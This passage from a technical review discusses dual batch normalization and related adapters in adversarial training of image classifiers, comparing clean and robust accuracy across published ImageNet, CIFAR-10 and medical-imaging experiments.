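The subscript c stands for clean and a for attacked. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a deviation of 1.0 on clean images, and 0.8 and 1.3 on attacked ones. The mixture has a mean of 0.65 and a deviation of about 1.17. After normalization, the clean activations have a mean of −0.13 and a deviation of 0.86, and the attacked ones have a mean of 0.13 and a deviation of 1.11. Neither group has the mean of 0 and deviation of 1 that the layer is supposed to produce, and a single scale and shift can't correct both. With two layers, each group is normalized with its own statistics.

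Xie and Yuille compared the stored statistics for 20 randomly chosen channels of a trained dual-BN network and found larger means and variances for attacked images than for clean ones. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that the separate statistics explain the benefit of dual BN, because the second BN layer also adds a second scale and shift.

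### One training step

A dual-BN training step begins with a batch of clean images x. PGD turns them into attacked images x′. In AdvProp, a version of dual BN described below, the network uses its adversarial BN layers while PGD runs, so the attack targets the same branch that trains on the result. The clean batch then passes through the network with the clean BN layers, and the attacked batch passes through with the adversarial ones. The training loss combines the two results:

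$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12 L(\theta,\mathrm{BN}_{clean},x,y)+\tfrac12 L(\theta,\mathrm{BN}_{adv},x',y)$$

The shared weights θ receive gradients from both terms. The scale and shift in each BN layer receive gradients only from that layer's images, and each layer keeps its own running averages.

The second set of layers adds only about 9% more computation with PGD-10. Plain adversarial training needs ten passes through the network to build the attack and one to update the weights, and Dual BN needs one more for the clean batch.

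### What each branch achieved on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 from scratch on ImageNet for 110 epochs, using 30-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They tested it with PGD-2000, which takes 2,000 steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Forcing one particular error is harder than causing any error, so these robust accuracies are not comparable with those from untargeted attacks.

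| Training images | Normalization | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | One BN | 78.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Attacked only | One BN | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| Both | One BN | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| Both | Dual BN, clean branch | 79.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Both | Dual BN, adversarial branch | 64.4 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| Both | Group normalization | 67.5 | 52.1 | 39.0 |

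With a single batch normalization (BN) layer, adding clean images to the adversarial training data nearly halved accuracy under PGD-2000, a 2000-step attack. This drop did not appear under the ten-step PGD-10 attack, where the network trained on both clean and adversarial images did best. With dual BN, which keeps separate statistics for clean and adversarial inputs, the adversarial branch recovered almost all of the lost robustness, but its accuracy on clean images was 13.6 points lower than that of the single-BN network trained on the same mixture.

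Compared with a network trained only on attacked images, which is the fairer baseline, Dual BN's adversarial branch gained 2.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points under PGD-2000. The loss under attack was this small only when training used 30-step PGD. With 20 steps, the branch gained 5.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.1 under attack. With five steps, it gained 2.3 and lost 4.7.

Group normalization did better than the adversarial branch on both measures. It computes statistics separately for each image, over groups of channels, so clean and attacked images never affect each other's statistics, and it needs only one set of layers. It is therefore an alternative to dual BN for avoiding mixed statistics, though switching to it would be awkward for a developer whose pretrained checkpoint already contains BN layers.

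Xie and Yuille found that with perturbations limited to 8/255, a single-BN network stayed robust to strong PGD attacks even when its training data included clean images. They suggested that weaker attacks leave clean and attacked images more alike. But on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues later found that a single-BN network trained on both kinds of image at 8/255 had 49.75% accuracy under PGD-10 and only 7.03% under AutoAttack. The datasets and networks differ, but AutoAttack didn't exist in 2019, so Xie and Yuille's result may partly reflect a weaker test.

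### AdvProp keeps only the clean branch

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used dual BN to raise clean accuracy rather than robustness. Its method, AdvProp, treats attacked images as extra training data that might reduce overfitting. It trains both branches but keeps only the clean BN layers at test time.

They trained on ImageNet from scratch with much weaker attacks than Xie and Yuille used, with perturbation limits of 1/255 to 4/255. Besides ResNets, they used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7 and B8. The table shows clean accuracy.

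| Network | Clean images only | Both kinds, one BN | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

AdvProp also raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%. For ResNet-50, training on attacked images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points with one set of BN layers but raised it by 0.4 points with two. For EfficientNet-B7, one set did nearly as well as two, so almost all of the gain came from the attacked images. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can learn features that suit both clean and attacked images.

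The two branches also differed less in larger networks. On clean images, the adversarial branch was 3.4 points less accurate than the clean branch in EfficientNet-B0 and 1.9 points less accurate in B7. Deploying the adversarial branch might therefore reduce clean accuracy less in a large network, at least with attacks as weak as 4/255.

Xie and colleagues don't report either branch's accuracy under adversarial attack. They found accuracy gains on other difficult images, including a rise from 37.7% to 44.7% for EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. These photographs don't test resistance to an attacker who can adjust pixels to fool the network.

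Training on clean and adversarial images together also worked better than training on one and then the other. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7 on adversarial images and then fine-tuned it on clean ones, it reached 84.8% accuracy, which was higher than with ordinary training but lower than with AdvProp. The smaller B3, trained the same way, did slightly worse than with ordinary training. They suspect that fine-tuning on clean images overwrote some of the features learned from adversarial ones.

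### Choosing a branch at test time

Zhang and colleagues measured both branches on clean and attacked images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, using ten-step PGD.

| Limit | Normalization | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | One BN | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 |
| 8/255 | Dual BN, clean branch | 94.91 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 8/255 | Dual BN, adversarial branch | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 |
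| 16/255 | One BN | 93.70 | 29.86 | 0.48 |
| 16/255 | Dual BN, clean branch | 94.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16/255 | Dual BN, adversarial branch | 61.84 | 31.67 | 23.14 |

(Some of their tables give 22.51% instead of 23.14% for the last AutoAttack result.)

At 8/255, the clean branch is 12 points more accurate than the adversarial branch on clean images but has almost no resistance to attack. It behaves much like a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images, which had 94.0% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, even though it shares its convolutional weights with the adversarial branch, which has 46.19% accuracy under AutoAttack. Quoting that figure together with the clean branch's 94.91% clean accuracy would be misleading, because neither branch achieves both.

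A deployed system can't simply use the clean branch for clean images and the adversarial branch for attacked ones, because it doesn't know which images someone has altered. If it has to use one branch for everything, the better choice depends on how common attacks are. For a share q of attacked images, the average accuracy in percent is

$$\text{clean branch: } 94.91(1-q)+0.10q,\qquad \text{adversarial branch: } 82.77(1-q)+46.19q$$

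The two averages are equal when q, the fraction of images attacked, is about 0.21. Below that, the clean branch has the higher average. But an average is a poor guide for a system such as a malware or content filter, where an attacker can alter every image they submit and needs only a few to get through.

A detector could send suspicious images to the adversarial branch, but an attacker who knows about it can search for a perturbation that fools both the detector and the clean branch. Suppose the detector catches 90% of attacked images, wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and makes errors independent of the classifier's. Clean accuracy would be about 94.3% and robust accuracy about 41.6%, a much better combination than either branch gives alone. If the attacker always gets past the detector, however, robust accuracy falls to 0.10%. Any robust accuracy claimed for such a system should therefore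 be measured with attacks on the detector and classifier together.

Another option is to use separate layers only during training. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) criticizes earlier dual-BN methods for needing "test-time oracle selection", meaning that something must tell the system which layers to use. Its method trains with two sets of layers but sends every test image through the set trained on attacked images. This removes the need to choose, but those layers never processed clean images in training. Any gain in clean accuracy must therefore come from the shared weights or other parts of the training method.

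Changing the loss can also make a second set of normalization layers unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues trained a single-BN network at 16/255 with an added Kullback–Leibler term like the one in TRADES. Its clean accuracy was 68.86%, 7.0 points higher than that of the dual-BN network's adversarial branch, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly higher, at 23.60%.

### Did dual BN close the gap on medical images?

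Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, claimed that dual BN made adversarially trained models as accurate as standard ones. They trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT images of lung tumours, using ten-step PGD with perturbations limited to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255. They don't state whether the networks started from random or pretrained weights.

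They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the disease than to a randomly chosen scan without it. On the CT images, the standard model had an AUC of 0.952 and the dual-BN model had 0.955. On the MRI scans, their AUCs differed by at most 0.003 for each of three grades of ligament injury.

The X-ray results varied more. The AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.853 for an enlarged heart but fell from 0.865 to 0.791 for a collapsed lung. The average across all seven conditions fell slightly, from 0.871 to 0.864. Han and colleagues found no significant differences, but they required p < 0.001 and the X-ray test set had only 202 scans, so they could easily have missed real differences.

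All of these scores are for unattacked scans, and the paper doesn't state which set of BN layers produced them. If the clean set did, the result resembles AdvProp's and doesn't show that a robust model can match a standard one, because the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clean branch would have little or no robustness. The paper gives no score under attack for either branch of the dual-BN model. It includes a curve of performance under a repeated gradient attack, but describes it as a test of plain adversarial training, before introducing dual BN.

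Han and colleagues compared the features in different layers of the network separately for each branch. The pattern of similarities between layers resembled that of a standard network when clean X-rays passed through the clean BN layers, and that of an adversarially trained network with one BN when attacked X-rays passed through the adversarial BN layers. This fits the evidence from CIFAR-10 that dual BN stores two quite different classifiers in shared weights.

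### Starting from a pretrained checkpoint

Dual BN does not by itself anchor the model to the pretrained checkpoint. Its clean layers compute their statistics from the new task's clean images using the current shared weights, and the loss has no term that keeps the statistics or the weights close to the checkpoint. A developer can initialize both branches with the checkpoint's BN layers, but the copies then change during training. TWINS, by contrast, uses frozen pretrained statistics in one branch and sends adversarial images through both.

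Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on attacked ImageNet images and fine-tuned just its BN layers on clean ones. In a few epochs, clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, which recovers nearly two-thirds of the gap to standard training. They don't report how much robustness remained. When they instead took a standard network and fine-tuned only its BN layers on attacked images, it had 0% accuracy under PGD-2000. Adding adversarial BN layers to a standard checkpoint is therefore unlikely to make it robust unless the shared weights change too.

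*Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) adds dual BN to a pretrained network. It fine-tunes the later layers for 20 epochs, using the original BN layers for clean features and a new set for perturbed ones. But it perturbs features inside the network instead of pixels, and it aims to classify images from unfamiliar domains. Success at this would not show robustness to PGD or AutoAttack.

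Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, also used several sets of BN layers during pretraining and then fine-tuned the network adversarially. Their pretraining method, AdvCL, is a form of contrastive learning, which needs no labels and trains a network to give similar features to different versions of the same image. AdvCL uses one set of BN layers for unattacked images, one for images attacked through the contrastive loss, and one for images attacked through a classification loss. The classification loss uses artificial labels, made by grouping similar images.

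Fan and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned the whole network for 25 epochs with TRADES and ten-step PGD at 8/255. ACL, an earlier contrastive method, uses two sets of batch normalization layers. Each table cell lists clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Pretraining data → new task | Supervised adversarial pretraining | ACL | AdvCL |
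|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 79.86 / 46.19 | 82.19 / 49.27 | 83.62 / 49.77 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | 52.22 / 21.61 | 56.61 / 23.63 | 56.77 / 24.72 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 62.78 / 33.10 | 62.65 / 32.50 | 63.52 / 34.70 |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 55.85 / 29.18 | 57.16 / 28.68 | 61.56 / 30.51 |

Only the last two rows involve fine-tuning on a different dataset. In those rows, AdvCL beat supervised pretraining by 0.7 and 5.7 points in clean accuracy and by 1.6 and 1.3 points under AutoAttack. ACL had slightly lower robust accuracy than supervised pretraining in both and higher clean accuracy in only one, so its advantage on the original datasets mostly disappeared on the new one.

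We can't credit these gains to the extra BN layers, because AdvCL also differs from supervised pretraining in its loss, the versions of each image it uses, and its artificial labels, which come from a network pretrained on ImageNet. When Fan and colleagues removed those labels and trained only a new last layer on clean CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy fell from 80.85% to 77.73% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.45% to 48.89%. They didn't test AdvCL with fewer BN layers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ACL paper compared one set of BN layers with two and found one set much worse, which suggests that separate layers can help during adversarial pretraining.

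Fan and colleagues also don't state which of the three sets they kept for fine-tuning. The choice could matter because the set for unattacked images would start the network close to a clean classifier, while either adversarial set would start it closer to a robust one.

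## Is it the separate statistics that help, or the separate scale and shift?

Dual BN works mainly because each branch has its own learned scale and shift. Two research groups found that a network with one shared set of statistics and two sets of scale and shift parameters does about as well as full dual BN. Separate statistics alone are less reliable. At 8/255 they gave a good combination of clean and robust accuracy, but at 16/255 the network had no resistance to AutoAttack when it used clean statistics. Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks trained from scratch.

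### Testing each ingredient alone

Zhang and colleagues built two partial versions of dual BN. One normalizes clean and attacked images with the statistics of the mixed batch, then applies a different scale and shift to each kind. The other normalizes each kind with its own statistics, then applies the same scale and shift to both. They trained both versions the same way as their dual-BN network, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 and AutoAttack.

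| Statistics | Scale and shift | Used at test time | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | One BN | 88.06 / 49.75 / 7.03 | 93.70 / 29.86 / 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | Adversarial branch | 82.77 / 51.33 / 46.19 | 61.84 / 31.67 / 23.14 |
| Shared | Separate | Adversarial scale and shift | 81.86 / 50.99 / 44.63 | 60.02 / 30.89 / 23.43 |
| Shared | Separate | Clean scale and shift | 94.74 / 0.10 / 0.04 | 94.30 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
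| Separate | Shared | Adversarial statistics | 85.49 / 49.39 / 42.96 | 55.91 / 21.92 / 10.64 |
| Separate | Shared | Clean statistics | 89.22 / 49.48 / 42.95 | 86.35 / 1.08 / 0.00 |

Separate scale and shift parameters gave almost the same results as dual BN. At 8/255, the network using the adversarial parameters was 0.9 points less accurate than dual BN's adversarial branch on clean images and 1.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. At 16/255, it was slightly more robust. With the clean parameters, the network had high clean accuracy and almost no robustness, like dual BN's clean branch.

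The last row is more interesting for a developer who wants to keep clean accuracy. At 8/255, the network with clean statistics had 6.45 points more clean accuracy than dual BN's adversarial branch and 3.24 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. A deployed system could achieve both figures together because they belong to the same branch. Adversarial statistics gave the same accuracy under AutoAttack but 3.7 points less clean accuracy.

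At 16/255, that advantage disappeared. Clean statistics gave 86.35% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack, while adversarial statistics gave 55.91% and 10.64%. The network had the same learned parameters in both cases, so changing only the means and deviations was enough to remove its weak robustness.

Statistics can have this effect because, as the first section noted, changing them can be equivalent to changing the scale and shift. Rearranging the BN formula makes this explicit:

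$$\mathrm{BN}(h)=\frac{a}{\sigma}\,h+\Big(b-\frac{a\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the earlier example, a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on clean images, and 0.8 and 1.3 on attacked ones. With a shared scale of 1 and shift of 0, the clean branch computes h − 0.5 and the adversarial branch computes about 0.77h − 0.62. Separate statistics therefore give each branch its own effective scale and shift, but training can't choose these values freely because they depend on how the images activate the channel. Separate learned scales and shifts remove that restriction, which may be why they still worked at 16/255.

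The trade of 6.45 points for 3.24 is less impressive if a simpler change could achieve it. Giving clean images more weight in the loss might also raise clean accuracy while lowering robustness somewhat, but Zhang and colleagues kept the weights equal throughout. They also report no repeated runs, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

### Why PGD-10 alone would have misled

Most of the single-BN network's apparent robustness disappears under AutoAttack. Under PGD-10 alone, it looks like a better choice than dual BN. At 8/255, its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points below that of the adversarial branch, and its clean accuracy is 5.3 points higher. At 16/255, it seems better still, with 93.70% clean accuracy and 29.86% under PGD-10.

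The PGD-10 results also don't show the benefit of separating either the statistics or the scale and shift. Excluding any that use the clean scale and shift, the versions in the table are all within two points of each other under PGD-10 at 8/255, but under AutoAttack the single-BN network is at least 35 points behind the others.

Doubling the limit raised the single-BN network's clean accuracy from 88.06% to 93.70%, which is suspicious because stronger attacks in training normally lower clean accuracy. Perhaps the network learned to recognize the patterns that PGD leaves and handled those images differently from clean ones. An attack that leaves other patterns would then get past this defence. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

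### Normalizing attacked images with clean statistics

If attacked images needed their own statistics, normalizing them with statistics from clean images should reduce robustness. Zhang and colleagues first tested this in a network whose weights were updated using only attacked images. At each training step, they also passed clean images through the network to compute the means and standard deviations for normalization. The network performed about as well as one that normalized attacked images with their own statistics.

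They then swapped the statistics in dual BN at 16/255, so that the adversarial branch used clean statistics and the clean branch used adversarial ones. With the swap, the adversarial branch had 59.56% clean accuracy and 22.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 61.84% and 22.51% without it. The table above gives the AutoAttack accuracy without the swap as 23.14%.

These tests suggest that mixed statistics are not why a single BN layer fails. A network can become robust with statistics from either clean or attacked images, so averaging the two should not reduce its accuracy under AutoAttack to almost zero. A single layer also lacks a second scale and shift, which may be the cause instead.

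The results show that clean statistics are compatible with robustness, which is encouraging for an anchor that keeps them. But Zhang and colleagues computed the statistics from the current network throughout training, whereas a pretrained checkpoint's statistics describe the signals that its old weights produced, usually on a different dataset.

In another of their experiments, they took a trained dual-BN network and inserted the clean branch's stored statistics into the adversarial branch, without further training. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.19% to 9.16%. They then recomputed the statistics by passing clean images through the adversarial branch, with its own scale and shift, until the running averages settled. This raised accuracy to 46.55%, slightly higher than with the original adversarial statistics. Although both replacements came from clean images, only the recomputed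 statistics matched the activations in the adversarial branch.

Restoring a checkpoint's original statistics after adversarial fine-tuning would therefore probably do harm, because the weights have changed. A developer could instead pass clean images from the new task through the fine-tuned network and store the resulting statistics, which requires no gradients and little computing time. Zhang and colleagues found that this didn't reduce robustness, but they don report clean accuracy with the recomputed statistics, so any gain in clean accuracy is unknown. Freezing the pretrained statistics from the start differs from restoring them afterwards, because the weights can adapt to them during training.

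Recomputing the statistics did not make the clean branch robust. With the clean scale and shift, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% even when the statistics came from attacked images.

### The dispute over two domains

Xie and Yuille supported their case for dual BN with plots showing clearly different statistics for clean and attacked images. Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in this comparison. The input to a BN layer has usually passed through earlier BN layers, which in a dual-BN network apply a different scale and shift in each branch. If the adversarial branch multiplies a channel by 1.5 and the clean branch multiplies it by 1, a later channel that depends only on this one, through a linear step, will have a 50% larger standard deviation in the adversarial branch, even if both branches receive the same images.

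To remove this effect, they passed clean and adversarial images through the same scale and shift. The statistics for the two kinds of image were very close, but differed greatly when the images went through the two different sets of parameters. They first compared 20 random channels in one layer, then measured the Wasserstein distance in every layer. This distance is how far one set of values has to move to match another. With the adversarial scale and shift, the distance between the clean and adversarial statistics was close to zero throughout the network.

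They also compared attacks with random noise on a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images. At 16/255, random noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack lowered it to 0.00%. Yet both shifted the BN statistics by similar amounts, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to how harmful a perturbation is. An attack can change the model's prediction by pushing activations in a few damaging directions, without much effect on each channel's mean or variance.

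If the same holds in fine-tuning, most of the drift in BN statistics comes from changes in the weights, scale and shift rather than from the attacked images. A weight penalty would then limit much of the drift indirectly, although it can't prevent the part the images cause. Zhang and colleagues did not study a pretrained network on a new task, where the new dataset would also change the statistics.

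The small gap is also hard to reconcile with their result at 16/255, where switching only the statistics changed clean accuracy by 30 points. They measured the gap in networks that also had separate scale and shift parameters. When the statistics are the only difference between the branches, training may exaggerate that difference so that the network can treat clean and attacked images differently. Similar plots for a network with only separate statistics would help settle this.

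Differences between stored statistics remain a common argument for separate BN layers. In *UNIFY*, Tareen and Yuan (2026) train one network on five datasets, from handwritten digits to natural photographs, and give each dataset its own BN layers. They plot the layers' statistics and cite the differences as evidence that sharing would not work. Digits and photographs surely produce different signals, but each set of layers also has its own scale and shift, so the plots can't show how much of the difference comes from the images.

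*DAT* (2024) assigns images to BN layers by their content rather than by whether they have been attacked. It trains on original images and on versions with recombined frequency content, and attacks both. Original images and their attacked versions share one set of BN layers, while the recombined images and their attacked versions share another. This division is easier to justify if attacks barely change the statistics.

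Zhang and colleagues propose that dual BN helps because clean accuracy and robustness are different tasks that each benefit from some parameters of their own. To test this, they gave a network one shared set of BN layers but two linear output layers. At 16/255, the adversarial output had 60.72% clean accuracy and 16.50% under AutoAttack, and the clean output had 91.43% and 1.30%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was about six points lower than with dual BN, though they consider the results comparable. So separate parameters at the end of the network help, but not as much as a separate scale and shift in every BN layer.

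### The same result on ImageNet

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) reached a similar conclusion earlier, on a larger dataset, in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on clean and attacked ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to 4/255. When both kinds of image shared the same statistics, scale and shift, robust accuracy collapsed during training. When they shared statistics but had separate scale and shift, robust accuracy matched that of dual BN, at a little over 34%, and clean accuracy was also similar.

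In the version with shared statistics, the robust branch used the stored running averages even during training, instead of computing new statistics from each attacked batch. The paper doesn't specify whether only the clean branch updated those averages. If it did, the network became robust even though attacked images were normalized with clean statistics throughout training.

Rebuffi and colleagues treat the separate parameters as adapters, small sets of weights that specialize a shared network for different kinds of data. They looked for the smallest adapter that worked in ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. This transformer uses layer normalization instead of BN, so it has no stored statistics to separate. They trained with two-step PGD and tested with 40 steps, both at 4/255.

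| Training | Parameters used at test time | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | All | 82.64 | 0 |
| Attacked images only | All | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both, everything shared | All | 82.37 | 0 |
| Both, two sets of layer-norm scale and shift | Clean set | 83.63 | 0 |
| Both, two sets of layer-norm scale and shift | Adversarial set | 77.65 | 50.02 |
| Both, two classification tokens | Clean token | 83.56 | 0.01 |
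| Both, two classification tokens | Adversarial token | 77.69 | 49.87 |

A classification token is a learned vector that the transformer processes alongside the pieces of the image. Adding a second token worked as well as adding a second set of layer-norm parameters, and it added only 768 parameters instead of about 38,000. So the separate parameters don't have to be in the normalization layers.

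Neither adapter came close to combining the clean accuracy of ordinary training with the robustness of adversarial training. Compared with training only on attacked images, the adversarial layer-norm set gained 0.8 points of clean accuracy but lost 6.2 points under PGD-40. With slightly more weight on the attacked images, the two-token version reached 78.25% clean accuracy in its robust mode, 1.4 points higher than plain adversarial training. Its robust accuracy under a mixture of AutoAttack and another strong attack was 49.55%, 4.6 points below the 54.15% for plain adversarial training. This is a worse trade-off than Zhang and colleagues found with clean statistics at 8/255.

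Separate parameters also failed when the training attack was too weak. With either of two single-step attacks, the robust mode had 0% robust accuracy, and the clean mode's clean accuracy was more than a point below that of ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect catastrophic overfitting, in which the training attack stops fooling the network but stronger attacks still can. They saw the same collapse in a fully shared transformer trained with two-step PGD. This lends some support to the idea that the single-BN network of Zhang and colleagues learned a defence specific to its training attack.

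Their adapters also allow a compromise between the two modes. If φ stands for the separate parameters, a developer can use

$$\phi_\beta=\beta\,\phi_{clean}+(1-\beta)\,\phi_{adv}$$

The network is in its robust mode at β = 0 and its clean mode at β = 1. Halfway between the two tokens, clean accuracy was 81.49%, and robust accuracy fell gradually as β increased. The same approach worked with layer-norm parameters. It gives a single classifier for all images.

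Interpolation worked because the two modes shared almost all their weights. When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the weights of a normally trained transformer and an independently trained robust one, clean accuracy was 0.14%. An adversarially fine-tuned network and its pretrained checkpoint are more closely related than those two transformers, but they were not trained to share weights as the two modes were, so it is unclear whether interpolating only their scale and shift parameters would work.

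### What there is to anchor in layer normalization

Layer normalization computes a new mean and deviation for every input:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)=a\odot\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+b$$

Here h is the list of features at one position in the network, μ(h) and σ(h) are its mean and standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own scale. If the features are 1, 2 and 3, normalization turns them into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22 before the scale and shift. If an attack doubles all three, the output stays the same. Other images in the batch don't affect the result, and the layer saves no averages for use at test time.

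A pretrained transformer with layer normalization has no stored statistics to drift or freeze. In its normalization layers, only the scale a and shift b can be anchored, and these are ordinary weights, so a distance penalty on all pretrained weights already covers them. BERT and RoBERTa use layer normalization, and the penalty that Dong and colleagues tried on them preserved little or no clean accuracy. Anchoring the scale and shift alone might work differently.

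Rebuffi and colleagues found that layer normalization and group normalization also need separate scale and shift parameters, even though neither uses batch statistics. A ResNet-50 with either method lost almost all its robustness by the end of training when it had one set of these parameters, but matched dual BN when it had two. This suggests that mixed statistics don't cause the trouble with a single BN layer.

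This contradicts Xie and Yuille's finding that group normalization does as well as dual BN's adversarial branch. Rebuffi and colleagues used an untargeted attack, and they attribute the difference to Xie and Yuille's targeted attack, which is easier to withstand.

The failure was less complete in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 and AutoAttack at 16/255. Instance normalization computes statistics separately for each channel of each image. The paper's labels for the transformer's (ViT) two sets seem to be swapped, since they assign 0% robust accuracy to the adversarial set. The table therefore reverses them.

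| Network and normalization | One scale and shift | Two sets, adversarial set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer | 75.12 / 18.81 / 11.80 | 62.56 / 26.98 / 16.90 |
| ResNet-18, group | 81.85 / 21.94 / 14.50 | 70.27 / 29.36 / 18.30 |
| ResNet-18, instance | 92.55 / 23.06 / 1.20 | 52.29 / 25.27 / 16.10 |
| ViT, layer | 92.21 / 33.60 / 1.84 | 58.02 / 30.08 / 12.44 |

A second set raised accuracy under AutoAttack in every row but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 40 points. With group normalization, a single set gave 11.6 points more clean accuracy and 3.8 points less robustness, which some developers would prefer. Instance normalization failed almost completely even though it never mixes clean and attacked images, which is strong evidence against the statistics explanation. PGD-10 would again have led to the wrong choice for the ViT, because accuracy under that attack is higher with the single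 set than with the pair.

### Removing normalization

In 2022, removing BN altogether looked like a way around the problem. A ResNet-50 without normalization layers, trained on both clean and attacked ImageNet images, reached 74.06% clean accuracy, only two points less than with ordinary training. Adversarial training with BN gave 59.28%. Under PGD, accuracy was 23.56% without BN and 13.57% with it.

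Rebuffi and colleagues report that the method is less robust against stronger attacks. Like Zhang and colleagues' single-BN network, it combines high clean accuracy with apparent robustness under PGD. The gain of nearly 15 points in clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that removing BN eases the tradeoff with robustness.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found the opposite effect on clean accuracy. Its method limits how much the convolutional layers can amplify a change in their input, but BN layers partly undid this limit by amplifying the signal again. Removing the BN layers made the models more robust, but also harder to train and noticeably less accurate on ordinary test images.

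Removing BN is an awkward way to preserve a checkpoint, since the pretrained weights were trained with those layers. Omitting normalization makes more sense when the network was pretrained without it, and recent work has made such networks more practical. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each layer normalization with tanh(αx), where α is learned. This function limits extreme values without computing statistics, and the resulting transformers match or exceed the performance of the usual ones. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports even better results with a similar S-shaped function. These results are for ordinary inputs and don't show how the networks behave under attack.

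### Pretrained transformers

No published experiment appears to test separate or anchored layer-norm parameters in the adversarial fine-tuning of a pretrained transformer. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet transformer on five new datasets, but only on clean images. Average clean accuracy was 88.40% when they started from the network trained on both clean and adversarial images, 87.35% from an ordinary checkpoint, and 87.29% from an adversarially trained one. They did not measure robustness after fine-tuning.

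Their results suggest when it matters which set of parameters a developer keeps, a choice Fan and colleagues did not explain for their three sets of BN layers. When all the weights could change, starting from the adversarial or the clean token gave similar results (88.40% and 88.28%). When only the new output layer could change, the clean token was much better, at 79.27% compared with 72.65%. The choice may matter more in adversarial fine-tuning, where the starting point also affects robustness.

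*FullLoRA* (2024) gives a reason not to hold layer-norm parameters too tightly. It freezes the weights of ordinary pretrained vision transformers and trains small LoRA updates on attacked images. It argues that standard LoRA performs poorly because layer normalization scales features differently in ordinary and adversarially trained models, and low-rank updates cannot easily compensate. It therefore adds a new, trainable layer normalization before each LoRA module. If the explanation is right, a robust transformer needs a different scale and shift from those in its checkpoint, and anchoring them to the checkpoint would reduce robustness.

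More recent methods leave this question open because they adapt other parts of the network. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds learned tokens to pretrained vision transformers, much as Rebuffi and colleagues used a second classification token, but it is designed to keep the original model's features. The tokens are meant to stay secret, and an attack that ignores them is a much weaker test than PGD on the complete model. In one variant, *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025) trains only the bias vectors, on the grounds that they adapt easily to a change in the data. Its models remove haze from photographs, so the results are weak evidence about a classifier's accuracy.

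*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares LoRA on CLIP with and without adversarial training. In one comparison on ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 8.62% to 14.53% and lowered clean accuracy from 67.28% to 64.19%, a loss of about three points that an anchor on the scale and shift would be meant to recover. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tries to preserve CLIP's abilities with a feature penalty like FARE's and doesn't use separate normalization parameters for clean and attacked images.

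## What does keeping pretrained statistics beside new ones achieve?

TWINS trains a network with pretrained and new normalization statistics side by side. Adding it to adversarial fine-tuning from a robust checkpoint has raised clean accuracy by about two to three points on average. The average gain under AutoAttack is closer to half a point, and robust accuracy falls on some datasets. Simply freezing the pretrained statistics helps a robust network stay robust while learning a new task from clean images, but it lowers clean accuracy.

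### Freezing batch normalization while learning from clean images

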